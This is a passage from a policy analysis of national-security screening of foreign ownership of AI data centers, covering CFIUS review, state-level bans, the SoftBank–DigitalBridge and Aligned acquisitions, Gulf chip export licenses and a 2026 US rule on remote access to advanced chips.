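Exempting new construction from screening has some logic, because no American company's secrets change hands and the country gains capacity. The exemption makes sense if the concern is theft of know-how, but much less if the concern is sabotage, because the owner of a new data center can choose its equipment and tenants as freely as the buyer of an old one.

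Labeling data centers critical does not by itself change the tests that CFIUS applies to investors. Trump ordered in May 2025 that AI data centers at Energy Department sites be designated "critical defense facilities", and a bill introduced a year later would have the federal cybersecurity agency identify others that deserve protection.

States have started to act on their own, with blunter rules. A Florida law in force since July 2026 bars public utilities from knowingly supplying large facilities that "foreign entities of concern" own or control. A 25% stake counts as control unless someone shows otherwise. ArentFox Schiff reports that Arkansas prohibits certain foreign parties from controlling data centers, and that Texas has considered creating its own version of CFIUS. A flat ban applies without any review of whether a particular owner is dangerous, so every harmless owner it covers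 is a false positive. If a Florida utility had to cut off a data center that was already running, the center's American tenants would suffer first.

Federal officials have given investors little idea of which stakes in data centers would concern them. Chris Pilkerton, the assistant Treasury secretary who oversees CFIUS, told a Washington summit in June 2026 that the committee was concerned with AI technology itself but also with "the actual data centers and the structures associated with that", MLex reported. He said AI was "no different" for the committee, which asks how someone could turn a technology into a weapon or combine it with another, such as hypersonics. "Structures" could mean buildings or ownership arrangements, and an investor couldn't tell from these remarks whether a passive 10% stake in a Texas data center would be a problem.

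### SoftBank buys a data center investor

At the end of 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to buy DigitalBridge, which manages more than $100 billion in digital infrastructure. DigitalBridge's funds own large stakes in the data center operators Vantage, Switch and DataBank and in the fiber network Zayo, according to 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview. SoftBank paid a relatively small sum for control of the manager, about $3.1 billion, or $4 billion including debt, while outside investors had put up much of the money in the funds.

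SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge needed approval from CFIUS, the federal energy and communications regulators, and financial regulators in Singapore and Britain, according to MLex's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge will require US CFIUS, FERC, FCC approvals* (2025). It closed on September 30, 2026, nine months after it was announced, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* (2026). CFIUS therefore almost certainly cleared the deal, but any conditions remain confidential. SoftBank Group had announced that DigitalBridge would keep its chief executive, Marc Ganzi, and operate as a separately managed platform. SoftBank can change these plans unless CFIUS made them binding.

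Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, published its decision on a local license holder involved in the same deal. It found no public interest concerns and approved the change "without conditions". IMDA mostly considered competition, so its letter is weak evidence about security, but it shows a regulator can explain such a decision in public.

SoftBank is very unlikely to commit sabotage, and dependence on it is a more realistic worry. Ganzi told the Financial Times that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wants to control language models through shares in OpenAI, chips through the designer Arm, and power and data centers through DigitalBridge. "Control" overstates SoftBank's position at OpenAI, where it is one of several large investors. But another SoftBank company, SB Energy, is building large data centers for OpenAI. If SoftBank ran short of money, OpenAI could lose an investor and a builder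 at the same time.

That is plausible, because SoftBank was selling one of the largest junk bond issues in history to pay for its investment in OpenAI. Ganzi said SoftBank's balance sheet alone could not support Son's plans. A reviewer looking for hostile intent would miss this risk, and limits on technical access would not reduce it. Blocking the purchase might have increased it by removing a way for SoftBank to raise money from others.

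#### Gulf money in Aligned

A larger deal brought in Gulf money less directly. In July 2026 a group of investors completed the $40 billion purchase of Aligned, a Texas company with more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity built or planned. It was the largest data center acquisition on record, according to *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* (Dina, 2026). The buyers were the infrastructure arm of the American asset manager BlackRock, the Emirati fund MGX, and a partnership the two had founded with Microsoft and Nvidia. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's Temasek are anchor investors in the partnership (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

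Aligned Data Centers said that its managers and its Dallas headquarters would stay. The buyers have not published how they divided the ownership or who can appoint directors. The closing depended on regulatory approvals, and no security conditions have become public. The seller was Macquarie, an Australian company, so Aligned already had foreign investment. Officials would most need to know whether MGX can see how much capacity each customer rents, because MGX also owns shares in three competing AI developers.

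### American chips in foreign buildings

CFIUS has no jurisdiction when an Emirati company builds a data center in Abu Dhabi and fills it with American chips, because nobody has bought a US business. US officials have to rely on export licenses.

In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42, the investor in Cerebras. The plan included a five-gigawatt campus, with about three-quarters of the capacity that Aligned has built or planned across 51 campuses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly a third of its planned yearly share.

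Senate Banking Democrats object that China might gain access to Emirati data centers and use them to develop weapons. They also criticize G42's plan for showing American officials who uses its chips, because it lets G42 help write the standards it will be judged by. That is a good reason to have independent inspectors test the plan's checks, but it is not evidence that anyone has misused the chips.

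Building data centers in the Gulf carries some risks that American ownership would not remove. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. A US lab that depended on those buildings could have lost capacity even if every shareholder, operator and tenant had been American.

### When the tenant matters more than the owner

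For several years the main American chip controls depended on where the chips went and who received them. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if its data center is elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applied. The department let "bona fide" operators keep using chips they already had but, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out, did not define the term.

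A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian or American data center instead of owning one. This was possible because Commerce's old view that remote use is not an export applied to computing power as well as software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By January 2026 officials were paying more attention to renters. A licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants to list any remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are there.

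A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around chip controls through "remote computing arrangements". A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

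"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Even if G42's 35,000 chips were no faster than H100s, Chinese companies would cross the threshold by using about 2% of them.

This test does not depend on the nationality of the data center's owner. Suppose an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese AI lab, while an Emirati fund buys a building in Texas and leases it to Microsoft. The Malaysian rental could help a rival state train a powerful model, though it involves no foreign investment. The Emirati fund collects rent and may never be able to log in to a server. CFIUS could review the fund's purchase but has no authority over the Malaysian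 rental.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between them. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a center that opens with only Brazilian customers may need a license before it takes on a large Chinese one. Centers that were already supplying such customers must get a license by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips.

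A Chinese lab could still rent just under the limit from each of ten unrelated centers, for a total equivalent to about 7,500 H100s. Without fast links between the sites, it would struggle to train one large model across them. It could more easily run models it had already trained, so the rule is better at slowing training than at cutting off use.

Disguise is harder to deal with. A company like Manus, which moved from China to Singapore, might pass a test based on headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect ownership. Morgan Lewis warns that a customer's own certificate may not be enough when other facts look suspicious. Data centers will therefore face much the same problem as CFIUS, but with less intelligence. They also have reason to refuse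 harmless customers whose ownership is merely complicated.

The rule will also burden Chinese companies that want computing power for harmless purposes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, presumably the kind that suggest products or videos, but a Chinese hospital company training a large diagnostic model might need its supplier to get a license. Small customers are exempt because they fall below the threshold.

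Ownership still matters abroad. The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but largely exempts companies with American parents if the supplier reports the shipment. One argument for the exemption is that the owner chooses the tenants and keeps records of them, and an owner whom American courts can punish has more reason to keep honest records.

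Tenants of data centers inside the United States are less regulated. The November rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but ArentFox Schiff still described this as a proposal in 2026. A Chinese lab could therefore face a stricter check when renting chips in Malaysia than in Virginia.

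### Can officials undo a mistake?

If officials wrongly let a hostile investor see model weights, no later order can undo the disclosure. A data center stays in place, so officials can still inspect it, change who runs it or force a sale, and the next owner gets a working building. Finding a buyer should also be easier than it was for Jupiter Systems, given what investors paid for Aligned.

Delay can be expensive when computing power is scarce, especially if the investment is meant to pay for construction. A data center that is being sold keeps running during a review, but one that needs the money to build may sit half finished. Aligned's buyers committed another $5 billion for expansion when they closed the deal. Delaying that sum for six months would cost about $250 million at the 10% a year assumed earlier for Cerebras.

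Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a buyer has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and that six more months of investigation would settle whether it is hostile. If officials could never correct a mistake, as with leaked weights, clearing the deal at once would lose $400 million on average, so they should accept the $250 million cost of the delay. If they had a 75% chance of removing a hostile owner before it did any damage, the average loss would fall to $100 million, so they should let construction go ahead and keep watching the buyer.

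This result depends on catching the owner in time, and there are three reasons to doubt that officials would.

An owner could keep hidden access to a data center after a forced sale by leaving altered software in a cooling controller. Inspectors can count doors and cameras much more easily than they can check all the code. If the chance of catching the owner in time were only 30%, the average loss from clearing the deal would be $280 million, and waiting would again be better than clearing it.

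A foreign owner who planned to sabotage a data center only in a war would behave perfectly until the war began. Years of clean inspections would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the damage would be done before anyone could order a sale.

**Dependence.** A sale changes who owns a data center but doesn't create spare capacity. In the Jupiter case, more than ten months passed between Trump's order and the appointment of an outside manager. An AI developer that lost its main data center for ten months might never catch up. The US government couldn't force the sale of a center in Abu Dhabi, though it could refuse to license more chips.

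These objections are strongest against an investor that will operate the center or choose its equipment. A pension fund with a 5% stake and no right to enter the server halls would need someone else's help to do any of this, so the objections to it are weak.

Supporters of broad review would extend CFIUS's authority to new data centers, as Trump has proposed for new foreign projects generally. That would close a gap, but a harmless developer with 20 sites could face 20 reviews. To limit the delay, officials could review a developer and its standard equipment once, then review each new site only for its location and tenants.

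Those who favor narrow review would exempt financial investors and concentrate on sites near military bases and operators with known ties to adversaries. This approach works for most Gulf and Japanese investment in American data centers. It would miss a new data center in a remote place whose owner had hidden its backers, and it does not address dependence on a friendly investor such as SoftBank.

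The case for direct protection is stronger for data centers than for stakes in AI developers, because so many of the possible harms don't require owning shares. Tenants can hold their own encryption keys. Independent engineers can test the control systems before a center opens and after each major update, whoever owns it. American cloud companies could identify their largest customers at home as well as abroad. A developer that relies heavily on one supplier can rent from a second, which would also protect it against a supplier's bankruptcy, drone attacks and power cuts. These measures would burden American owners too, but officials could then clear most passive foreign stakes quickly and spend their time on the few investors who want to run the machines.
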